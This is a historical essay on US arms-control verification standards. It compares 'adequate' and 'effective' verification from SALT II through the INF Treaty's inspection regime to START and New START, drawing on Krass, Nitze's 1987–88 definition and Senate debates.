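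The administration called its standard "effective" verification, which Dewey explains meant in practice an emphasis on on-site inspection. Vice President George Bush took the idea furthest in April 1984, when he presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. It would have required each party to open all its military and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. Bush said that this went "way beyond" what the United States would have proposed a few years earlier. Moscow rejected the draft almost at once, although two months earlier it had agreed to let inspectors permanently monitor the destruction of chemical stocks.

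Officials also applied the new standard to treaties that earlier presidents had signed. Dewey reports that they judged the verification provisions of at least two, SALT II and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, not effective. The latter limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Krass points out that it also contained cooperative measures to improve each side's monitoring, which could not begin until the United States ratified it. The United States therefore went without these measures while it held out for better verification.

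### Could strict demands block agreements?

A government that dislikes an agreement can insist on verification that the other side is sure to refuse. Critics suspected the Reagan administration of doing this, and Krass gives them some support. The administration said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A 1984 newspaper analysis concluded that many of the officials who said this opposed the idea of a ban. Other specialists made a strong case that a ban would be highly verifiable.

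The long argument over a nuclear test ban is similar. In 1959 and 1960, opponents trying to show that a ban was unverifiable developed the idea of muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. More than twenty years later, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a case against a test ban that did not mention verification; he thought the United States needed the tests. The cavity method might still work, whatever the motives of the people who thought of it.

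Krass's most awkward example for Washington dates from May 1955, when the Soviet Union proposed international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields in the first stage of disarmament. An American delegate welcomed this as a reversal of the Soviet line. But the United States then broke off the talks against the Soviet delegation's wishes, and later withdrew its own earlier proposals. Perhaps some American officials had been more comfortable demanding inspections while Moscow was refusing them.

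Rostow's speech also suggests that verification was not his main objection to SALT II. He said one of the treaty's most fundamental defects was that it would have frozen the United States into nuclear inferiority. Someone who believed that would have opposed the treaty even if compliance could have been fully verified.

Krass, however, thinks that most American proposals reflected some real concern about verification. He cites the test ban talks, in which the United States first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified tremor, then asked for 20 inspections a year. Under Kennedy it came down to seven and was privately willing to accept six, while the Soviet Union offered three. A government that only wanted a refusal would have had no reason to keep reducing its demands. The American preference for inspection also changed little from 1960 to 1980, though some presidents were keener on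 agreements than others.

Krass wrote in 1985, before the best test of the administration's motives. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that year, moved towards accepting inspectors, and on 22 July 1987 he agreed to a worldwide ban on the missiles covered by the INF talks. On 24 August the Americans reduced their demands. According to Dewey, they now asked for short-notice inspections only at a limited number of declared sites instead of at all facilities. They also dropped a demand for continuous monitoring of factories and repair plants, although the final treaty included continuous monitoring outside one plant in each country.

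One explanation is that the United States didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. William Colby, the former CIA director, had predicted this reluctance, saying that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like having Soviet colonels in its secret workshops. Another explanation is that a complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. Both may be true. The administration signed a treaty once Moscow accepted inspection, so obstruction cannot have been its whole policy, even if some officials had hoped for it.

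### "Trust, but verify"

Reagan summarized his policy with a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai* ("trust, but verify"). He learned it from Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia whose book *Land of the Firebird* he had read. According to *The Reagan Years 1984-88*, on Massie's website, they first met on 17 January 1984 and met seventeen more times over the next four years. In The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014), she recalls a lunch shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. She told him that Russians liked to talk in proverbs and that this one might be useful, adding that as an actor he could learn it in a minute.

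The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians*, a report from the Moscow summit of May 1988, names Dmitri Shagin, a young Leningrad dissident, as a possible source of the proverb. Massie had questioned him at length about Russian proverbs and jokes, and Shagin said that while he was watching Reagan on television, "my words came out of his mouth." The two accounts are compatible, since Massie could have heard the proverb from Shagin and passed it on, though she could have heard such an old saying from many people.

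Reagan used "trust but verify" most famously on 8 December 1987, when he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty at the White House. He said it in Russian and English (Reagan 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). "You repeat that at every meeting," said Gorbachev, and the audience laughed. "I like it," Reagan replied. He then said that the treaty contained "the most stringent verification regime in history", with each side's inspection teams living on the other's territory.

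The proverb was useful at home as well. American politicians who supported arms control routinely said that they did not trust the Russians, as Colby did to the Senate and Walter Mondale did in his 1984 debate with Reagan. Soviet officials objected that verification should not rest on total distrust. In Reagan's phrase, Gorbachev heard an offer of trust in his own language, and American conservatives heard a promise to check. According to the Los Angeles Times, the phrase went a long way towards placating conservatives with deep reservations about the treaty.

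Trust and verification do not always support each other, despite the proverb. Krass describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely and another hardly at all. Both workers produced the same amount, but when the supervisors had to choose which one needed more watching, almost all chose the one they had watched closely. They seem to have suspected that he worked only because he was being watched. A state that complies under heavy inspection may face the same suspicion, because its rival cannot tell whether it would have complied anyway.

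The proverb also gives no measure of how much verification is enough. Carter could have used it to defend SALT II, which had satellites and no inspectors, and Bush could have used it to defend a plan to open every government building in the Soviet Union. Katz could have used it to justify verifying without end. Inspectors cannot use it to decide how many sites to visit, and senators cannot use it to judge how large a violation might escape notice. At the signing, Reagan boasted about how closely the two sides would watch each other, but he did not specify what they could expect to detect. The Senate still had to vote on the treaty, and Nitze, by then one of Reagan's arms control advisers, gave senators a definition of "effective".

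## Nitze's test and the INF Treaty

Nitze set out his definition of effective verification on 15 December 1987, a week after the INF Treaty was signed, in a speech to the National Press Club in Washington. Writers usually date the definition to the Senate hearings of 1988, when he gave it to senators. The State Department's text of the speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said that governments negotiate arms control treaties to limit an adversary's military capabilities, and that the purpose of verification is to make sure the treaties do so. He said the United States wanted to know that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, to detect this "in time to respond as necessary". According to Nitze, Reagan meant this when he called for effective verification.

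The better-known version also requires the response to be effective enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, takes this wording from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on START, which attributes it to Nitze at the INF hearings. Nitze testified to the committee on 28 January 1988, so the words probably date from then. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study of how to check limits on military AI, quotes them from a 1996 Senate report on the chemical weapons treaty.

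### What the definition requires

Like the SALT-era definition, Nitze's test excludes violations that have no military effect. In 1979 he had attacked Carter's officials for treating so few Soviet advantages as significant, but his INF test did not specify how many missiles would be significant. He tied significance to the treaty's purpose of removing the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that threatened American allies in Europe and Asia. A clerical error in a list of launchers would breach the text without restoring that threat, while several hundred hidden missiles might restore it.

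A hidden missile force still needs bases, repair shops, trained crews and occasional test flights. Nitze counted on American intelligence to notice some of these, so the United States did not have to find the missiles.

Detecting a violation in time was harder under the INF Treaty than under SALT II. Supporters of SALT II had relied on the ten years or so that a new weapon takes to get from research to deployment. But the SS-20 was already in service, so a violator only had to keep some of its existing missiles. Warning would have to come from its efforts to maintain a secret force or its preparations to use one.

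A response "as necessary" could be anything from a private complaint to withdrawal from the treaty, which required six months' notice. The later wording is more demanding because it judges the response by its result. If the Soviet Union used 100 hidden missiles to threaten Western Europe, a protest would be a response, but Moscow would keep its advantage. Under the later wording, the United States would have to cancel that advantage. It could not simply put its own Pershing II and cruise missiles back, since it would have destroyed them. Nitze pointed out that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe and could deliver some of them deep inside the Soviet Union.

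Critics thought the response to violations was the weakest part of the policy. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations, so Moscow kept the gains. It argued that unless the treaty set penalties, the Soviet Union would again have no incentive to comply. Some of the treaty's supporters partly agreed. Caspar Weinberger, who had recently left office as defence secretary, endorsed the treaty but told senators that the government should have specific plans for responding to violations.

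Nitze expected detection and response together to deter violations. A Soviet planner who thought the Americans would discover a violation and then do nothing would have little reason to hold back.

### The inspection regime

The regime began with an exchange of data at the treaty's signing. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and every site where it had made, repaired, tested, deployed or stored them. The Soviet Union declared 1,836 missiles at 128 sites, and the United States 859 missiles at 30 sites, according to a Congressional Quarterly summary in the CIA file. Soviet negotiators at first refused to supply a photograph of an SS-20, arguing that the Americans would never see one outside its canister, but they sent one on the morning of the signing.

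The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. From 1 July, teams of ten inspectors had 60 days to visit the sites and compare what they found with the inventories. In his official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones by then. These "baseline" inspections established a starting figure for each site but could not show that there were no other sites.

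Then the parties destroyed the missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. They had 18 months to eliminate missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, according to the presidential message in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. They had three years for the longer-range ones, with a first phase ending after 29 months, according to the treaty text at the Reagan Library (1987). Workers cut cruise missiles in half. Each side could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, but it could not encrypt the signals the missiles sent back, because encryption could have let it test a new missile while claiming to dispose of an old one. After a side had emptied a site and razed its missile facilities, a "close-out" inspection confirmed this.

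After that, inspectors could return at short notice. A team flew to an agreed entry point and only then named the site it wanted to see, and the host country had nine hours to get it there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quotas as 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 for each side. (Congressional Quarterly's summary gives these figures as totals for each period, which would have allowed only 45.) If American teams had chosen at random among about 130 sites, each site would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of a visit in an early year. This was enough to discourage the Soviet Union from moving missiles back to an old base, though it would probably have hidden them elsewhere.

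The missile factory at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were so similar that the United States could not be sure from a distance which one was leaving. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked outgoing traffic around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The treaty provided for at least three years of this monitoring and at most thirteen. The inspection regime ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's International Information Programs.

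At the gate, scales and infrared sensors measured each vehicle's weight and length. If a vehicle was big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, the inspectors could examine the cargo with imaging equipment, probably X-rays. They could also have a missile canister opened eight times a year, whenever they chose. Soviet negotiators had offered to open every thirtieth canister, which would have let factory staff predict which ones the Americans would see.

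The Americans also had to be able to trust readings that crossed Soviet territory before reaching them. They could not encrypt the readings, because Soviet officials wanted to see that the instruments were not spying, but anyone can forge unencrypted data. John Adam, in a Washington Post article of January 1988, described a method that Gustavus Simmons and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories were perfecting. A computer divides the data into 64-bit blocks and encrypts the first with a secret key. It compares the result with the second block bit by bit, writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and encrypts the new string of bits. It repeats this through the last block and attaches the final 64 bits to the readable data. The Americans repeat the calculation with their copy of the key, and if somebody has altered the data, the two results will almost certainly differ. Later they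 would give the Soviet side the old keys so it could check that the extra 64 bits had not carried a secret message.

Verification also relied on satellites. Six times a year for the first three years, the United States could tell the Soviet Union to bring all the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base into the open, so that satellite images could show whether any SS-20s were among them.

Harahan writes that the two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections between them in the first full year. In 1987, 35 countries had carried out five inspections in total under an earlier agreement on observing military exercises in Europe. The American government set up a new agency for the work and expected it to need up to 400 people and over $120 million a year.

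### Why Washington did not want inspections everywhere

None of this allowed inspectors to visit a building that was not on the list. The Reagan administration had originally wanted short-notice inspections almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, a position that civilian officials in the Pentagon promoted under the slogan "anytime, anywhere". But Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. Intelligence experts, military officers and weapons developers began to argue that this was undesirable, according to a report by Michael Gordon of the New York Times that the CIA kept with Nitze's speech.

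The administration gave up the demand in August 1987, then revived it in November with a compromise nicknamed the "Froot Loops plan". Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff explained it to the Soviet negotiators with the example of a factory that made the breakfast cereal. If they asked to inspect the factory, the government would consult the owners and let them in, but it could refuse a request to inspect a sensitive intelligence site, because each country would keep a list of exempt sites secret from the other. Some American negotiators wondered what would happen if the Soviet Union put too many places on its list. Others worried that some American sites were too secret to put on any list that might leak. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, dismissed the idea, and the administration dropped it.

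Nitze said at the Press Club that the United States had no guarantee against a hidden missile, and that only inspections at any time and place, without a right of refusal, would offer even the hope of such a guarantee. Giving Soviet inspectors that access was not in America's interests. Moscow was not the only obstacle to such inspections, since Nitze reported in the same speech that it had just accepted, in principle, challenge inspections without a right of refusal for a ban on chemical weapons.

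The right to inspect anywhere would probably have helped less than the slogan suggests, because inspectors would still have needed satellites and informants to know which buildings to enter. But no hiding place would have been permanently safe, and a violator would have had to worry about every defector who knew where the missiles were. The United States gave up this advantage to protect its own secrets.

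### How many SS-20s?

The Soviet Union supplied the inspectors' starting figures, and it had declared 650 SS-20 missiles. Peter Samuel of the New York City Tribune, relying partly on unnamed officials, reported in early 1988 that American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether to believe that number.

| Estimate of the SS-20 force | Missiles | Missiles above the Soviet figure | Extra warheads, at three per missile |
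|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet declaration | 650 | – | – |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 50 | 150 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate | 950 | 300 | 900 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 | 350 to 550 | 1,050 to 1,650 |
| Highest figure, from some analysts | 2,250 | 1,600 | 4,800 |

Analysts inferred the higher estimates rather than counting missiles they had seen. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed that each launcher had at least one spare missile. The Soviet Union had about 440 launchers in the field, which implied about 880 missiles, and the DIA added 200 to 300 for those in storage. Other analysts thought there might be five missiles per launcher. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's leading opponent, told his colleagues in a memorandum that the figure of 2,250 was derived, not detected, though he thought the assumptions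 were reasonable.

The CIA and the State Department had made the opposite mistake. In 1987 they estimated the force at 550 to 600 missiles, and the Soviet Union then declared 650. This made the Soviet figure more credible, because a government that planned to hide missiles had no obvious reason to declare more than its rival expected. But it also showed that the CIA had missed at least 50 missiles that the Soviet Union was willing to disclose, which cast doubt on its ability to count any that the Soviet Union wanted to hide.

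Samuel reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked DIA head Leonard Perroots to lower his estimate. One official said Perroots was ordered to do so and warned that he might be blamed if the treaty failed. He refused, saying no new intelligence justified a change. In the hearings, Helms asked why the DIA was keeping to its figure while the CIA and the State Department accepted the Soviet one, and suggested that somebody had "cooked" the books. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988), Nitze answered that agency estimates varied and that the Soviet data were on the whole within their range.

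If the draft estimate of 950 was right, the Soviet Union could destroy everything it had declared and still keep 300 SS-20s, nearly a third of its total. Those missiles could carry 900 warheads. Foreign Relations Committee staff calculated that the treaty would take 1,667 Soviet warheads and 429 American ones out of front-line service. The hidden warheads would therefore equal more than half of the Soviet reduction and more than twice the American one. NATO would meanwhile have given up the missiles it had deployed in reply to the SS-20.

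However, a spare missile is useless without a launcher. The extra missiles in the DIA's estimate were mostly reloads for launchers that the United States already knew about. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy those launchers too, so a secret force would also have needed secret launchers.

By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 654 SS-20 missiles and 509 launchers, according to Hafemeister. That is about 1.3 missiles per launcher, well below the two or more that the DIA had assumed. Either the agency had overestimated the number of reloads or the Soviet Union had hidden hundreds of them, and inspectors could not tell which from what they saw at the destruction sites. Later evidence favours the first explanation. A presidential report to Congress in March 1993, more than a year after the Soviet Union collapsed, listed several breaches of the treaty but no secret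 SS-20 force. Hundreds of hidden missiles would have been much harder to keep secret after the collapse, although Amrom Katz would have said that their absence from the report proved nothing.

### What an untested missile is worth

Nitze did not need the Soviet figure to be exact. He told the senators that no verification regime could guarantee that no missiles were hidden in the Soviet Union. But he said Moscow could keep a militarily significant force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

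Nitze reasoned that missiles deteriorate in storage, and that the only sure way to find out how badly is to fly some. Suppose nine out of ten SS-20s worked when the treaty entered into force. Five years later it might be eight out of ten or four out of ten, and without test flights Soviet commanders would not know which. Their crews would also be out of practice, since a satellite might spot a large mobile launcher being driven around the countryside. Nitze thought that the United States could detect tests, training and the upkeep of bases, and that without these activities the hidden missiles would have no military significance. Carlucci and Weinberger told senators much the same.

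The critics' main reply was that the United States could not find small mobile missiles. A January 1988 opinion article, "The Case Against the INF Agreement", argued that such missiles could be hidden under any roof and moved quickly, so inspectors might work diligently at the agreed sites while Moscow broke the treaty elsewhere. American intelligence partly supported this. Samuel reported an official assessment that the United States had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. A satellite designed to help find mobile missiles was still on the ground because of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. The arms control agency had not yet delivered the verification report that the law required.

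Using the arms control agency's method for SALT II, the chance that ten missiles hidden in separate places would all escape detection is only about 11 per cent. The chance would be much higher if all ten were in the same tunnel.

Nitze could accept most of this, because he was relying on signs of activity rather than on finding missiles in sheds. The SS-25 was a more serious problem for him because it was legal and mobile, and its first stage closely resembled that of the SS-20. Soviet crews could practise with it openly, and engineers could learn something about how SS-20 motors aged by testing similar ones. Samuel reported that 36 SS-20s had disappeared from bases that the Soviet Union was converting to the SS-25, and one suspicion was that they were still there in disguise. The right to have SS-25 bases opened to satellites addressed that suspicion, but not the crew practice or the motor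 testing.

Nitze's argument also depends on how long the missiles had been hidden. They would be most reliable in the first few years, when the Soviet Union had recently tested them and NATO had just destroyed its own. A government that wanted only to frighten its neighbours might not need them to work very well. If half of the 900 hidden warheads failed, the remaining 450 would still outnumber the American warheads that the treaty removed from the front line. Nitze therefore had a strong case that Moscow could not rely on a secret force for long, but a weaker one that it could gain nothing from such a force in the meantime.

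Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the arms control agency, had a simpler reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would cheat. He pointed out in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that an SS-25 could hit any target that an SS-20 could. Reagan had stopped observing the SALT II limits, so the Soviet Union was free to build more SS-25s openly and had no need to hide SS-20s. Each side also had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons that the treaty did not affect. Nitze thought it a "waste of assets" to use expensive long-range missiles on targets that an SS-20 could reach, but hiding a force of SS-20s for years would have been expensive too.

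Critics of the treaty used the same fact against it, asking what good it did to ban the SS-20 if the SS-25 could replace it. They had a point about the treaty's value, but their argument weakened their complaint about verification. If the SS-25 could replace the SS-20, a few hundred hidden SS-20s would have added little to the threat.

Halsted also thought the administration had oversold inspection. Americans would ask for a challenge inspection when intelligence had made them suspicious. If the inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviet Union had moved the evidence, and be no more reassured. He recalled that Gerard Smith had once said he preferred satellites to inspectors for monitoring the ABM Treaty, because inspections could create ambiguities of their own.

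### The Senate votes

Helms also complained that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed, and warned that it might attach them to weapons aimed at the United States. Carlucci answered that this would take some redesign and testing, that destroying the nuclear material was practically impossible, and that the United States wanted to keep its own. Other critics asked about missiles with ranges just below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. They wanted to know how anyone could tell if the Soviet Union extended the range of its 300-kilometre Scud but never tested it at full range.

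Opponents had a better chance of amending the treaty than of defeating it. An amendment needed only a simple majority, and a change to the text would have sent the negotiators back to Geneva. On 23 May 1988 Helms proposed delaying the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate. The Senate set this aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 1988). The same day, Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming lost by 68 to 26 on an amendment to prohibit producing missile stages that looked like, or were interchangeable with, those of the banned missiles (Voteview, 1988). Two days later Helms proposed letting either country withdraw if the other had supplied false information, and lost by 89 votes to 9 (Voteview, 1988).

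The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* lists the opponents as Helms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings, and reports that even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against.

The 93 senators who voted for the treaty did not necessarily all accept Nitze's reasoning about hidden missiles. Wallop's amendment dealt with the most specific weakness in the treaty, and it attracted twice as many votes as Helms's demand for certified figures. Senators also had other reasons to vote for the treaty. It required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the allies wanted it. Henry Kissinger, among others, thought it badly flawed but argued that rejecting it would damage NATO. Senator Alan Cranston, a supporter, said it would eliminate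 only 4 per cent of the superpowers' warheads, so the risk of being wrong was limited.

### Why START would need more

Many of the critics were already thinking about START, which would cut long-range weapons by half without abolishing them. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who supported the INF Treaty, warned against using its verification measures as a precedent for more important agreements.

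Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, notes that the INF Treaty was easier to verify because it was a total ban. Under a ban, a photograph of an SS-20 on the road after the deadline proves a violation. If the treaty had allowed 100 of them, the missile in the photograph might be one of the 100, so to prove a violation the United States would have to count 101 missiles at once or be able to tell a legal missile from an illegal one.

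A numerical limit would also have undermined Nitze's argument about reliability. A state allowed to keep 100 missiles can test some of them, train crews on them and run a factory for spare parts. It can then apply the test results to hidden missiles of the same type and send trained crews to operate them. Hidden missiles therefore need not lose their military value under a limit, so inspectors have more need to find them.

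Nitze himself said that START would need all the types of inspection in the INF Treaty, along with closer monitoring of factories and inspections of suspect sites, because it would limit weapons instead of banning them. The Soviet Union had agreed to suspect-site inspections, at least in principle. Carlucci told senators that START would have to let American inspectors visit any suspect missile site they wanted to. The United States had just declined to exchange nearly the same right in the INF Treaty, and its intelligence agencies and weapons developers still objected to it.

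Negotiators also had to agree on how to count warheads. Each side declared how many warheads each type of ballistic missile carried, and the other would check by inspecting deployed missiles. Bombers were harder because ground crews could easily change the number of cruise missiles on board, so the two sides agreed to count a fixed number for each type of bomber, whatever it actually carried. They had not agreed on the numbers. The United States still wanted to ban mobile long-range missiles, which would have meant it did not have to count them.

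If mobile missiles remained legal, one way to count them was to tag the permitted ones. In one scheme Adam describes, a factory would stamp an intricate pattern on each missile with a special mould, then break the mould once it had stamped the permitted number. In another, inspectors would record the natural texture of a small patch of each missile's surface. Any missile found without a valid tag would be illegal, much as any SS-20 was illegal under a ban. But a tag had to be impossible to copy or move to another missile, and it could not help the other side target the missile that carried it. In January 1988 a senior administration official said that studies of tagging had not yet produced a practical scheme.

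## Whether the two standards differ

Nitze's definition of "effective" verification has almost the same parts as the SALT-era definition of "adequate" verification, even though critics had called the "adequate" verification of SALT II too weak. Krass quotes the SALT-era wording in the SIPRI chapter. Christopher Ford (2009) quotes the fuller version of Nitze's definition in *FMCT Verification*, an article on a proposed ban on producing nuclear weapons material.

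| Part of the test | "Adequate" verification in the SALT years | "Effective" verification, Nitze's fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which violations matter | Cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance" | Going beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way" |
| Who detects them | "our intelligence" | "we" |
| How soon | "in time for the United States to respond effectively" | "in time to respond effectively" |
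| What the response must achieve | Nothing further | "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" |

The older definition already contained the word "effectively". In his December 1987 speech, which is in the CIA file, Nitze asked only that the United States detect violations in time to respond "as necessary". Brown said much the same in 1979, when he promised detection in time for "whatever action the situation required".

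The effective standard's only new clause is the one about denying the violator the benefit of its violation, and it probably adds little. If the Soviet Union deployed 100 secret missiles and the United States answered with 100 of its own, the response would satisfy both definitions. The definitions could differ if the United States could not match the missiles and imposed trade sanctions instead. An official might call the sanctions effective because they hurt the Soviet Union, even though it would keep its advantage. But Brown probably would not have accepted sanctions as an effective response under his own standard.

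Later writers included the same requirement in "adequate" verification. Woolf describes the SALT-era test as detection in time to respond and offset any risk to security. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, a historical survey, defines adequate verification as detection in time to "negate any advantage gained by the violator". It also credits the INF Treaty, which Nitze treated as a model of effective verification, with winning wide support for the "adequate" standard. In 1988 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed sixteen principles of verification, beginning with the need for verification that was "adequate and effective". It did not distinguish between the two words.

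### Krass's verdict

Krass concluded in 1985 that the distinction was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" that the Reagan administration used to mark its break with earlier policy. Governments still had to find the level of verification that would reassure them and their citizens, and he thought the name would not matter much if they did.

He wrote two years before Nitze gave his definition and three years before the first INF inspections. He relied mainly on Rostow's principles and on remarks by officials, who had not yet made the goals of the new standard entirely clear. Nitze's later definition supports his verdict better than anything he had then.

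The word "effective" was also slow to come into common use. In June 1982, well into Reagan's first term, Lowenthal's study for the Congressional Research Service still discussed the "adequacy" of verification for Reagan's START proposal.

Still, Krass thought something had changed. He noted that dictionaries connect "effective" with words like "active" and "adequate" with phrases like "barely satisfactory", and he took "effective", the new term, to imply a more active role for verification. He quoted one statement of this view that called for "a positive assessment that the agreement is being carried out", not just a finding that nobody had detected an important violation. He also thought Reagan's officials were more suspicious of Moscow than their predecessors and demanded more of it. The new word could therefore reflect a real change in policy without defining a new threshold.

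### Demands outside Nitze's definition

Much of what people associated with "effective" verification, including its burden of proof, came from the Reagan administration's practice and does not appear in Nitze's text. Krass asks whether a government should presume cheating until monitoring proves compliance, or presume compliance until monitoring proves cheating. A "positive assessment" comes close to requiring proof of compliance. Nitze's definition requires only that the United States be able to detect a significant violation. He told senators in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for long without the Americans seeing some sign of it, which Brown could also have said about SALT II.

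Rostow wanted treaties that made ambiguous situations less likely. Nitze's definition does not mention ambiguity, so a treaty could meet it even if it led to constant arguments about minor matters. Nitze did value clear drafting, and according to Woolf he based his confidence in the INF Treaty partly on the clarity of its text. START was less clearly drafted. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) points out that START prohibited "concealment measures" but allowed "concealment practices" at missile bases, and defined neither term.

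Rostow had also wanted to choose the limits first and then design the monitoring to fit. Nitze's definition applies equally well to a treaty negotiated in the reverse order. The INF Treaty followed Rostow's order, since Reagan proposed abolishing the missiles in 1981 and the two sides settled the inspections years later. START followed it less closely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate committee that the United States had not been able to find any verifiable limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, and the treaty left these missiles out. Verification was not the only reason, because the United States was also ahead in this technology and wanted to keep its advantage. But Shearer had criticized the SALT negotiators for leaving out what they could not easily monitor, much as START did.

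The biggest practical change was how much access the United States demanded. SALT II relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, while the INF Treaty put inspectors inside missile bases. Nitze's definition does not require inspectors, since a treaty without them would meet his test if satellites alone could detect every significant violation in time. The SALT-era definition did not exclude inspectors either. Carter's officials did without them partly because the Soviet Union would not have let them in.

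Another difference, according to Woolf, is that Reagan's officials thought the United States should be able to detect violations that created no military risk, because it would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. Nitze's definition does not cover these violations. James Baker, secretary of state during the START negotiations, extended it to some of them when he said that effective verification also meant detecting "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk to American security.

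Ford calls the combined test the "Nitze-Baker standard" and considers it the closest thing to an official standard. Baker's addition is the clearest difference in wording between "effective" and "adequate", though the arms control agency had already considered combinations of small violations in its 1978 assessment of SALT II. Baker wanted the United States to detect a pattern of marginal violations even if the military advantage was still small, but his wording did not specify how many violations make a pattern.

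### START and the missing number

START was a harder test of the standard than the INF Treaty because it limited weapons instead of banning them. According to the Senate committee, American intelligence could count deployed silo-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers "with virtual certainty". It was much less sure about mobile missiles in storage. The director of central intelligence said that his analysts could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for stored missiles. He judged that the Soviet Union had not hidden several hundred or more, but he did not rule out a smaller number.

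The treaty allowed each side 250 spare mobile missiles, so finding one in storage did not prove a violation. The parties recorded the missiles' serial numbers, which inspectors could compare with an agreed list, instead of using the elaborate tags scientists had been studying. This made it harder to bring an undeclared missile into a declared base, but didn't help much if the missile stayed elsewhere.

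Counting warheads was also difficult. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that each of its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried three warheads, and American intelligence could not tell whether this was true. Inspectors would be able to check ten missiles a year. The committee expected these checks to help show, over time, whether at least the silo-based missiles were carrying too many warheads.

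The United States gave up some stronger verification measures. Its negotiators had wanted to monitor the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, because monitoring would have made it harder to build extra mobile missiles in secret. They dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief negotiator, Linton Brooks, acknowledged that this reduced confidence that nobody was producing or storing missiles at undeclared sites. Carlucci had told senators in 1988 that START would have to let inspectors visit any suspect missile site. Under the final treaty, either side could request a "special access visit" to any facility, but the other could refuse.

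Officials nevertheless said that START "as a whole" was effectively verifiable, much as Carter's arms control agency had called SALT II adequately verifiable despite its weak points. The United States accepted weaker monitoring of cruise missiles under SALT II, and of cruise missiles and bombers under START, because it wanted freedom for its own.

The Joint Chiefs thought the cheating the intelligence agencies had imagined would have minimal military significance. But they would not say how many secretly deployed missiles would be significant, saying only that Russia had "little military incentive" to cheat. Without that number, nobody could fully check whether START met the standard, because nobody could tell whether American intelligence could detect cheating before it reached a significant level.

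The committee would have preferred the Joint Chiefs to specify which types and levels of cheating would be dangerous before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. It presumably worried that the military would otherwise consider cheating significant only if the agencies could detect it. It also pointed out that a country may violate a treaty for reasons that make little sense to American military planners.

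By the time the committee reported in September 1992, the Soviet Union had broken up, and the intelligence director doubted that its successors could cheat in sophisticated ways in the near term. The committee said its general confidence depended on this. It said the same gaps in monitoring "would prompt much more concern" if the Soviet Union were still united, aggressive and militarily effective.

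### The dispute over New START

Woolf's 2011 study defines a treaty as "effectively verifiable" if the United States can be confident of discovering any violation that matters militarily in time to respond and cancel the threat. This short definition leaves out Baker's patterns of small violations. She defines "adequately verifiable", the SALT-era standard, in almost the same words, except that it requires "high confidence". Woolf also finds that the two standards seemed "quite similar" when officials testified in support of treaties.

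Supporters of New START used this threshold of military significance. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) says verification should give each party confidence that it can detect any militarily significant violation "before security is jeopardized". In a later paper for the association, also titled *New START Verification*, Thielmann (2010) argued that the treaty would permit the same high confidence in compliance as START had, using more focused and modern methods.

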